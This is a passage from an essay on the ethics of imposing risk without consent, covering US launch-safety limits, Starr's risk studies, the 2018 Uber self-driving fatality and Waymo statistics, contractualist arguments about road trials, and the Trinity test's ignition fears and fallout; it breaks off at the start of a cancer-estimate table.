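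There is no limit on the passengers' own risk. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68, and a company could legally offer a seat at those odds to anyone who understood them. Congress has barred the FAA from regulating a vehicle's design or operation to protect the people on board, unless a flight has killed or seriously injured someone or come close to it. Legislators did not want to hold back a young industry with rules based on too little experience. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently until January 2028.

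Part 450 of the regulations, which took effect in 2021, treats people on the ground very differently, setting two main limits on the danger from each launch. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of being killed or seriously injured. The expected number of such casualties among the public as a whole must not exceed 0.0001, or an average of one per 10,000 launches. Earlier rules allowed 0.00003 for each of three hazards (debris, explosions and toxic gas), until the FAA replaced these with the single combined limit in 2016. In August 2025 President Trump ordered a review of Part 450, so the rules may change again.

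To estimate expected casualties, an analyst works out the chance of each kind of failure, multiplies it by the number of people the failure would probably hurt, and adds up the results:

expected casualties = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

This has the same form as McCarthy's measure of the burden of a risk, with casualties in place of harms. For example, a hypothetical rocket might fly over farmland and then near a town. If it broke up, its debris would hit anyone standing within a total area of 0.02 square kilometres.

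| Where the debris falls | Chance | People per square km | Casualties if it happens | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| Town | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | 0.00024 |

The total is more than twice the limit, so the company cannot launch on this route. If it can avoid the town without adding risk to the farms, the total falls to 0.00004 and the launch satisfies the rule. The calculation does not include the passengers, so a rocket that was almost certain to kill them would easily pass if it flew over empty ocean.

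The first route would have met the limit on individual risk. If the town has 10,000 people, each person's chance of becoming a casualty is 0.0002/10,000, or 1 in 50 million, far below 1 in a million. Smith's example of the chemical in the river showed that spreading a danger over more people can bring it within a limit on individual risk. The launch rules prevent this by also limiting the total risk, so they are better designed than a limit on individual risk alone. HSE similarly proposed that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should be intolerable if its chance exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year.

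However, the launch limits apply per flight, not per year. If a site held 100 launches a year and each exposed a nearby resident to a 1 in a million risk, that resident would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. This equals HSE's limit for the public, although the American figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths.

The rules also recognise a group between passengers and strangers, people who must stay at a launch site to do essential work for another company. The rules allow them an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, ten times the limit for other members of the public. The launch company must notify them of the launch but does not need their signatures. The notice tells them about the danger and lets them prepare for it, which an unwarned bystander cannot do, but it does not mean they have agreed to the risk.

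Rocket debris can also reach people who live under another government. In January 2025 SpaceX's Starship broke up after launching from Texas, and pieces came down over the Turks and Caicos Islands. There were no reports of injuries, though the FAA received a report of minor damage to a car. A passenger's written consent under Part 460 could not have accepted that risk on the islanders' behalf. American rules instead limit the risk to third parties and require the operator to carry insurance for their claims. Passengers waive their claims against the US government before they fly.

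### Starr's factor of a thousand

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much it matters to people whether they choose a risk. He assumed that society had gradually worked out a roughly satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, researchers could use accident statistics to infer which risks people found acceptable, instead of asking them.

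Starr compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of its benefit in dollars. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and private flying, he measured the benefit by what the average participant spent on them. For involuntary ones, such as the public's exposure to electric power, he measured it by their contribution to the average person's income. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit could lead people to accept eight times the risk.

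Starr's factor of 1,000 depends largely on counting risk by the hour. Suppose electricity kills people at a rate of r per hour and hunting kills hunters at 1,000r. A person who lives with electricity for all 8,760 hours of the year runs a yearly risk of 8,760r from it. If he also hunts for nine hours, that adds 9,000r. The two yearly risks are almost the same, even though the hourly rates differ by a factor of 1,000. Regulators who set yearly limits should therefore not simply copy Starr's factor, and the limits above for workers and the public differ by far less.

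Accident statistics also don't necessarily show how much risk people accept. Electricity may kill few people because insulation is cheap, rather than because the public refused to accept more deaths. Hunting may be dangerous because nobody has found a way to make it safer that hunters would tolerate. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that his results depended heavily on his assumptions and choice of figures.

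Psychologists asked people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to nuclear power, and how much safer, if at all, each should be. Participants also rated each risk on nine features, including whether people faced it voluntarily, how well they understood it, whether they could control it, whether it could kill many at once, and how much they dreaded it.

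On average, the participants thought existing risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found a satisfactory balance. They accepted more risk from voluntary activities, but made similar allowances for familiar or controllable risks. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that dread, lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and involuntary exposure tend to occur together. People particularly wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored highly on this combination. Some of the effect Starr attributed to choice may therefore come from the other features, but it is hard to say how much because they so often accompany involuntary exposure. The participants in the first study were a small group of politically active people in one American town, so its exact ratings should not be given much weight.

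These findings explain what people object to, but not whether they are right to object. A neighbour may dread a reactor and hardly notice a chemical works that is ten times as likely to kill her, though she has consented to neither. Her dread may be a good reason to give her more information, or even more protection, but the operators of the chemical works owe her a justification whether or not she is afraid of it.

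### Accepting one risk and being asked to accept another

According to the argument from comparison, people who already accept risk X should also accept risk Y if Y is no larger. HSE estimated that someone who climbs alone for five hours every weekend has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a year. Suppose a chemical company builds a plant beside this climber's house and exposes him to a 1 in 10,000 risk. When he objects, the company points out that his hobby is a hundred times more dangerous.

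The company is right about the sizes of the risks, but it has not answered his objection. He decided that the pleasure of climbing was worth the danger, and he can stop when the weather turns, whereas the plant gives him no pleasure and he cannot turn it off. His willingness to run a large risk for one purpose is no evidence that he would accept a small one for someone else's, just as a person who gives a large sum to charity has not agreed to let a stranger take ten pounds.

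The argument also does not account for how risks add up. If Y is acceptable because it is no larger than X, then so is the same risk from a second plant, and from a third. Ten plants at HSE's public limit would expose the climber to a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, the most that HSE thinks a large group of workers should face. Each company could truthfully say that its own plant was no more dangerous than the traffic, but the climber already faces the traffic, and each plant adds to that risk.

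The premise that people accept X may itself be false. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads when HSE wrote its guidance, but a mother who crosses a busy road to reach the school has not approved of that many deaths, and may have spent years asking for a crossing. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it, and someone who tolerates a risk because she has no practical alternative has not given anyone permission to add to it.

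HSE warned that the same 1 in 1,000 risk can mean different things to different people, depending on how much choice they have and how they feel about the danger. It also recognised that people demand that extra risks be much lower when others impose them. But it based its limit for workers on the risks miners and oil workers already faced, and many of them might have preferred safer work. The comparison does not show that those existing risks were justified, an objection Segal and Wendler also made about firefighting.

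Comparisons still have more modest uses. If the climber claims that no risk as high as 1 in 10,000 is ever reasonable, he contradicts himself by climbing at weekends. A government with a limited budget should also want to know that one hazard is a thousand times more dangerous than another, because it can save more lives by dealing with the more dangerous one first. And people who find "one in a million" frightening may be reassured to learn that it was roughly the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home.

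Nobody can ask every neighbour about every plant, so a defender of risk comparisons might say that what people put up with elsewhere may be the best available evidence of what they would agree to. For some risks this is plausible. Most people want gas in their homes, and in the late 1990s it killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year. If a new heating system were no more dangerous and kept the same households just as warm, their use of gas would be decent evidence that they would agree to switch, because they would get a similar benefit and the new risk would replace the old one. A chemical plant that sells its products abroad and adds its risk to all the others would need a different justification, even if it were just as safe.

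## Automated cars tested on public roads

HSE pointed out that its limit on risk to the public matched the average risk of dying in traffic. People are so used to traffic that they rarely think of drivers as imposing a risk on them. A company that tests automated cars may make the roads a little more dangerous for a while, but it promises to make them safer later. The person in the driver's seat has agreed to be there, but pedestrians have not agreed to the test, though they may gain a lot if the roads do become safer.

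### Tempe, 2018

A self-driving Uber car struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never identified her as crossing the road. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

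Uber had accepted several risks on behalf of people outside the car. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its staff routinely encountered them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its engineers delayed emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. They also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests because the two companies' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

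In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department or formal safety plan.

The operator in the driver's seat had taken the job, completed three weeks of training and travelled the route 73 times with the software in control. On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and thought an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also pointed out that people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that Uber filmed its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. The operator had accepted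 some risk to herself, though not much, since she was wearing a seat belt in a large car, and she was unhurt. Her job was mostly to control a risk to other people, and she could not accept that risk for them.

Arizona's acceptance of the risk was even less specific. A governor's order in 2015 allowed companies to test automated cars without applying for permission. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required companies testing with a person in the car only to obey the ordinary law. California made companies apply for a permit. An elected governor can authorise tests on the public's behalf, but nobody in Arizona's government had examined Uber's, so the state can hardly have approved testing a car with Volvo's emergency braking switched off.

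Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB listed her crossing among the factors that contributed to the crash. It also thought that the methamphetamine in her blood might have impaired her judgement. She accepted at most the risk from drivers who would brake when they saw her, even if, as a defender of Uber might say, anyone who steps into a road at night gives implied consent to the risk from traffic. A pedestrian cannot tell from the kerb that a car will wait a second before it responds to an emergency. Gardner would let a court reduce damages for carelessness like Herzberg's, but that does not mean she consented to the risk.

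When Uber returned to public roads that December, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. It had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. Any public benefit from the tests did not depend on leaving out these precautions.

### Robotaxis and supervised software in 2026

Driverless taxis are now common in several American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The company compared its first 271 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with estimates for human drivers. It reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.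 For the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, the newspaper article *Data* (2026) gives Waymo's figures as 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.98 for the average driver.

These are Waymo's own numbers, but outside evidence is consistent with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). A journalist read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026).

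The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths, too few to show reliably whether Waymo's rate is lower. City streets also differ from the national average. Infobae also reports that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which ordinary new cars can have too. The insurers' institute itself warned that current data collection is too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

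Raw crash counts can also overstate the risk. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it had also put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80 per cent of this year's crashes there caused no apparent injuries.

A good average safety record can also hide a particular danger to children. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo announced a recall and changed its software. However, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November federal regulators began asking whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents they were reviewing happened after it. Waymo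 says it has received no citations since March.

None of these figures apply to the software that carmakers sell to private drivers, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. The driver is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, so a low crash rate could be due to either the driver or the software. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on such software contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, and research it cites suggests that people watch a system less carefully the more reliable it is. An owner who switches the software on accepts a risk to himself, but he also exposes people such as the cyclist in the next lane, who hasn't accepted the risk and probably can't tell which cars are using the software.

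### Why no driver asks

If Uber needed Herzberg's consent, it seems every other driver on the road that night needed it too. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a ten-mile trip carries on average about a 1 in 8 million chance that someone dies. The paralysis problem arises again here, because no driver could ask all the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers along the way, and one refusal would rule out the trip.

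Limiting the right to high risks raises a further difficulty, because someone has to decide whether the threshold applies to a single trip or to traffic as a whole. A single trip is safe enough to pass any sensible limit. In traffic as a whole, 36,560 deaths among about 330 million Americans give each of them a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 9,000. Even if only a tenth of that came from other people's driving, it would still exceed the 1 in 100,000 at which Saner would have let a court step in. The threshold would therefore forbid traffic while permitting every trip. A company could exploit this by presenting its test programme as thousands of separate, almost harmless journeys.

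McCarthy's alternative is to keep the right and let good reasons outweigh it. This works well for an ambulance, but Smith's complaint that it makes the right too weak applies to someone who drives across town for ice cream. McCarthy also needs to explain what is wrong with Smith's roulette with 100,000 revolvers, when the risk may be no greater than that of some everyday activities. He suggests that the player intends to endanger his victim, whereas the driver only foresees a danger. Smith replies with the example of a man with a broken toaster who is offered toast if he plays this roulette on his neighbour. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but what he does is hardly any better. Nobody at Uber wanted to hurt a pedestrian, but that would do little to excuse the company either.

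Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to be fair to both sides by recognising two rights. Everyone has a right not to face risks of relevant harm from others without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. Banning some risks altogether would restrict freedom too much, while generally permitting others would do too much damage to people's well-being. This describes the problem well. It would presumably be wrong to ban careful driving, but it is less clear how to classify an unfinished machine driving at 45 miles per hour, and a company's freedom to run tests seems less important than a person's freedom to get about.

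Smith discusses Robert Nozick's suggestion that driving is acceptable and Russian roulette is not because driving is a normal and important part of people's lives. Smith doubts this explanation. Making toast would still be innocent if hardly anybody owned a toaster. And if a town had played roulette on its residents for generations, the custom would not make it acceptable, because a practice also needs to be fair.

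### Reciprocity

The legal scholar George Fletcher gave one account of fairness in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that in many American liability decisions, an injured person could recover damages if the defendant had exposed him to a risk greater in degree and different in kind from the risks the injured person imposed in return. When an aeroplane falls on a house, the aeroplane's owner should pay, because the people in the house posed no comparable danger to the aeroplane. When two aeroplanes collide in flight, each had put the other at much the same risk, so neither owner owes the other anything unless one of the pilots flew badly. Borrowing from John Rawls, Fletcher proposed that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

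For drivers, this solves much of the paralysis problem. Each puts the others at a similar risk and gets the use of the roads in exchange, so no driver has a complaint against another who drives carefully. But Fletcher was writing about who should pay after an accident, and the claim that reciprocal risks are permissible goes further. His account also leaves out anyone who doesn't drive. A woman pushing a bicycle poses almost no danger to a person in a Volvo, whether or not the car is driving itself. Applied strictly, reciprocity would also rule out ordinary driving near children.

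Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) addresses this by counting exchanges of different kinds of risks and benefits, as well as the risk that drivers impose on each other. A woman who has never held a licence still eats food delivered by lorry, may one day need an ambulance, and may have a gas boiler that puts her neighbours at slight risk. Most non-drivers could probably say that ordinary traffic passes Hansson's test and works to their advantage, though a child killed by traffic outside her school would have received very little of that benefit.

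Road trials are a harder case than ordinary traffic because pedestrians and children bear the risk of a trial without running trials of their own, which makes the risk one-sided in Fletcher's sense. Any benefit to them has to come later, through safer streets. It could be large, since even people who never ride in a robotaxi would benefit if robotaxis rarely hit anyone, and by Waymo's figures pedestrians gain about as much as anyone. But although the company expects to provide this benefit, nobody can be sure in advance that it will arrive, whereas non-drivers already benefit from ordinary traffic, which delivers their food.

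Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that California, as a testing ground, is taking on "a lot of that trial and error". If the cars prove safe, cities that refused the early tests will benefit equally without having run the same risk. Every city would prefer that, but the tests have to happen somewhere, so a fair system would need some way of sharing them out. Leaving them to whichever state scrutinizes them least is unlikely to distribute them fairly.

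### A trial that helps some people and endangers others

Suppose a company wants to test its cars for two years in a city of a million people. The trial would add 2 in a million to each resident's chance of dying on the road over those two years. It has an even chance of working. If it works, the improved cars would lower each resident's risk by 10 in a million over the following decade, so the expected reduction is 5 in a million. By then 300,000 of the original residents will have moved to places without the cars, and 300,000 newcomers will have replaced them.

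| Group | People | Trial | Later | Total change per person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 700,000 | +2 in a million | −5 in a million | −3 in a million | −2.1 |
| Leave | 300,000 | +2 in a million | 0 | +2 in a million | +0.6 |
| Arrive later | 300,000 | 0 | −5 in a million | −5 in a million | −1.5 |
| Total | | | | | −3.0 |

Someone who adds up deaths would approve of the trial because it saves an expected three lives. Contractualists object to this adding up. On T. M. Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We test this by comparing one person's objection with another's, so small gains to many people cannot be added together to outweigh a grave loss to one.

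Philosophers disagree about whether to judge the objections by people's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them. Johann Frick defends the first view, called ex ante contractualism, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). If no resident knows whether she will move away, each has a 70 per cent chance of still being there to benefit. Her risk changes by

2 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.5 in a million

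so everyone in the city can expect to be safer, and the trial looks justifiable to each of them. This depends heavily on the chance of success. If it is below about 29 per cent, every resident expects to lose, and the estimate will probably come from a company that wants to go ahead.

Some residents, however, know they will not benefit. A student in her final year may already have a job in another city, and a man with a terminal illness will not live to see the safer streets. For them, the trial adds a risk of 2 in a million and brings no benefit. A contractualist could still allow it, since stopping it would leave those who stay with a risk 3 in a million higher than if it continued, and newcomers with one 5 in a million higher, so their objections to stopping it are stronger. Hansson's test is stricter. The exposure does not work to the student's advantage, and she could fairly ask for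 something in return, or at least for the company to avoid the roads around the university until its cars are better.

Suppose the trial is over and has killed two people, as expected. If it worked, ten people who would have died in the following decade will live. Each of the ten would have had as serious an objection to stopping the trial as each of the two has to running it, and Scanlon allows numbers to decide between equally serious objections. If it failed, nobody has gained anything that could be set against the two deaths. The decision to run the trial then looks justifiable only if the trial worked. An empty chamber doesn't justify Russian roulette, and the trial's result likewise can't be the right guide for the city, which had to choose beforehand.

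A more careful version of the ex post view makes the judgement in advance. We may not know who will die, but we can be fairly sure that somebody will, and that this person's objection will be as serious as possible. Judging this way takes the victims seriously, and the trial in our example could still be permissible, because it also offers a fair chance of saving more people from being killed. But the paralysis problem returns with ordinary driving. Much of what people get from cars is convenience, and no single person's convenience matters as much as a death, so if the gains cannot be added together, nobody may drive to the beach.

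Ex ante contractualism avoids this by weighing the victim's objection according to her risk beforehand, but this can give the objection too little weight. A company could expose a million people to a 1 in a million risk, expect to kill one of them, and face only a million tiny objections. The same difficulty arose with Smith's river, and the American launch rules address it by limiting expected casualties as well as individual risk. Regulators could do the same for road trials. With a limit on expected casualties, the ex ante view seems the better guide for a city deciding whether to allow a trial, because it uses only what people can know at the time.

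It also gives a fairly clear answer about Tempe. A contractualist has to compare the tests with the other ways Uber could have run them. Even a resident who welcomed automated cars, and expected to live to see them, could reasonably have rejected tests with one operator and Volvo's emergency braking switched off. A second operator and Volvo's system would have lowered her risk and left the promised benefit much the same. Uber could have known this before the crash. The record of the driverless cars around Phoenix today, which belong to a different company, Waymo, does not change the answer.

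## The Trinity nuclear test of 1945

The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb, like Uber's engineers, had to decide based on what they knew beforehand. They set it off on 16 July 1945 on a 100-foot steel tower in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) gives the size of the explosion as about 21 kilotons, the energy released by 21,000 tons of TNT.

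The Trinity physicists exposed people outside the project to two risks without asking them. One was that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the physicists. The other was radioactive fallout, which mainly threatened people who lived nearby. The atmosphere did not ignite, and we now know it could not have, but fallout landed on ranches and villages.

### Whether the air could burn

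Physicist Edward Teller first raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, fusion might heat the surrounding air and keep spreading. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the laboratory that built the bomb, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, worked through the problem and thought ignition extremely unlikely.

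Teller later gave the question to Emil Konopinski. The two apparently wrote a first report in 1943, but the one usually cited, which they wrote with Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats Trinity as a precedent for AI developers' choices, but wrongly implies that the physicists had the 1946 report before the test.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the calculation. The reaction that worried Konopinski, Marvin and Teller most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, and releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit that physicists use for the energy of single particles. The fragments heat the surrounding air. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons pick up some of the heat and give it off as X-rays, which escape through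 the transparent air. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. The three physicists therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they touched and that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, the safety factor stayed above 1. It fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

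The Trinity bomb could not have come close to starting a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, containing about 4 × 10^31 nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone would need 6 × 10^32 MeV. Trinity's 21-kiloton explosion released about 5.5 × 10^26 MeV, less than a millionth of that.

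Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. They left open the possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

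Later work supported them. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. After a magazine article revived the fear, Batzel (1975), who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, called ignition "completely impossible" in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. He described computer calculations that used an imaginary 375-megaton bomb and implausibly high reaction rates. Even with these assumptions, the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

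It is harder to say how sure anyone could reasonably have been in July 1945. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reproduces a 1991 interview in which Bethe said he had been completely certain that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke think that nobody could rule ignition out without measured reaction rates. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Bethe's confidence seems reasonable given so large a shortfall in energy, but it rested on theory that nobody had tested at such temperatures.

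### Compton's "three in a million"

Many accounts of Trinity say that Compton set a limit on the risk of ending the world. The limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in the *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped if the calculated chance of the explosion vaporising the earth had been more than about three in one million, and it was slightly lower.

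Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

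Buck may also have been at fault. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

However, Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, and doubts that he would have let it stand if it misrepresented him. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and that he regarded three in a million as roughly the highest risk the project could justify. This is plausible, but it is evidence of what Compton may have thought in 1959 and does not show that anyone applied such a limit in 1945.

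About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so at the limit, a three in a million chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths would have been nearly 7,000. Kent thinks that if we would reject a project certain to kill that many people, we should reject the gamble too, because a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. He would add something for the future generations who would never be born. The war was still killing thousands of people a day, and somebody might have accepted 7,000 deaths to end it sooner. But Compton would also have been accepting the risk on behalf of people in Sweden and Switzerland, who were not in the war.

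### Sharing the danger

If the atmosphere had ignited, the physicists would have died with everyone else. This makes Trinity an unusually good case for testing the argument from shared exposure, that people may impose a risk on others if they are willing to run it themselves.

Their exposure does matter. It gives us reason to believe they meant what they said about the risk, since few people would wait in the desert for an explosion they secretly expected to end the world. It also gave them a strong motive to be careful, and they acted on it by checking a danger that hardly anyone outside the project had heard of. And no one could accuse them of protecting themselves at other people's expense, as Janet Parker might have accused the vaccinated staff of the smallpox laboratory.

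The argument goes wrong when it moves from their choice to everyone else's. Roughly speaking, it makes sense for someone to accept a risk of catastrophe if

p × L < b

where p is her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, L is how bad it would be by her own lights, and b is what she stands to gain if the project succeeds. The highest risk she should accept is therefore b/L. Compton's reported limit amounts to saying that, for him, b/L was three in a million. Other people can face the same explosion and reasonably put different values on all three.

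Even the physicists disagreed about the probability that the test would end the world. Bethe thought it was zero, while Compton, if Buck quoted him correctly, thought it was just under three in a million. Bethe was calm before the test because he trusted the calculations, so we can't infer from his calm that he would have accepted a risk he believed was real.

The gain varied much more from person to person. Compton and his colleagues had begun their work fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. An American soldier waiting to invade Japan still had a great deal to gain from the bomb, while a Swedish farmer had very little. People in Hiroshima shared the risk that the test would ignite the atmosphere, and if it didn't, the bomb would be ready to use on their city three weeks later.

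People also differ in how much danger they will accept for the same reward. A climber and his cautious neighbour may agree about the probabilities and benefits of a project but disagree about whether to go ahead, and the climber's willingness does not give him the right to decide for the neighbour.

People who share a danger can also misjudge it. In 1999 a panel of physicists considered whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would gradually convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. The panel would have been in as much danger as anyone. They argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. On one set of assumptions, this showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, yet they wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of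 error". With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 risk would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

Kent criticised the remark and the physicists removed it. They had theoretical reasons, which Kent did not dispute, for thinking the true risk was nil, but they had misjudged how reassuring their own figure was. Kent wants people to agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, and to include experts who have no stake in it. Those experts would face the same danger but would not be hoping to see the results, which is probably a better safeguard than exposure alone.

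The project could hardly have consulted the public about a secret weapon in wartime, though outside experts might have checked the calculations in secret. The public debate came afterwards. Eight months after the test, Bethe (1946) described wide discussion of whether a bomb could start a chain reaction in the air, and called the concern "very well taken".

### Fallout

The wind determined where the fallout went, so people could not have shared it equally. The test tower was so low that the fireball drew in desert sand, which melted, mixed with the bomb's radioactive remains and fell back to the ground. After the war, the government built test towers designed to keep fireballs off the surface. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that there is no known evidence that anyone considered this for Trinity.

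The project's staff at least knew that a test was coming. Its Health Group suggested that they watch through a welder's filter, and according to notes from a meeting before the test, they would look at the flash "only on their own responsibility". This resembles the old doctrine of assumption of risk. Local residents could not take responsibility for looking, because nobody had told them there would be a flash.

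The Army sent out teams to measure the fallout and had soldiers ready to evacuate people, but it evacuated nobody. The nearby air base announced that an ammunition store had exploded and that the Army might have to move a few civilians because of gas shells. With this cover story, the Army could have moved people without revealing the bomb, though it would have deceived them about the reason.

The heaviest fallout landed to the north-east, where many families drank rainwater collected from their roofs and milk from their own cows. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, reported a potentially very serious hazard from dust across a band nearly 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test be held at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The government later bought dozens of radiation-burned cattle from local ranchers but did not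 tell the ranchers' families what they had been exposed to.

Los Alamos returned to the subject of radioactive contamination after people near Trinity had been exposed. In *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, Reines reviewed how such contamination spreads, to help judge whether further tests were feasible without harming "American lives, well-being, and property".

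Nobody measured the doses that residents received, so researchers had to reconstruct them. A 2010 review for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation in some public places had reached about 10,000 times the rate now allowed, and that earlier assessments had left out what people ate, drank and breathed. In *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents from the 1945 Trinity Nuclear Test* (2020), Simon and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute combined old fallout readings with interviews about how people lived and ate in 1945. They concluded that only small areas immediately downwind received doses that were significant compared with natural radiation.

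In a companion study, *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity Radioactive Fallout* (2020), Cahoon and colleagues estimated how many extra cancers the test would cause by 2034 among the roughly 580,000 people who had lived in the state.

| Cancer | Extra cases, 1945–2034 | Share of all such cases |
|---|---|---|
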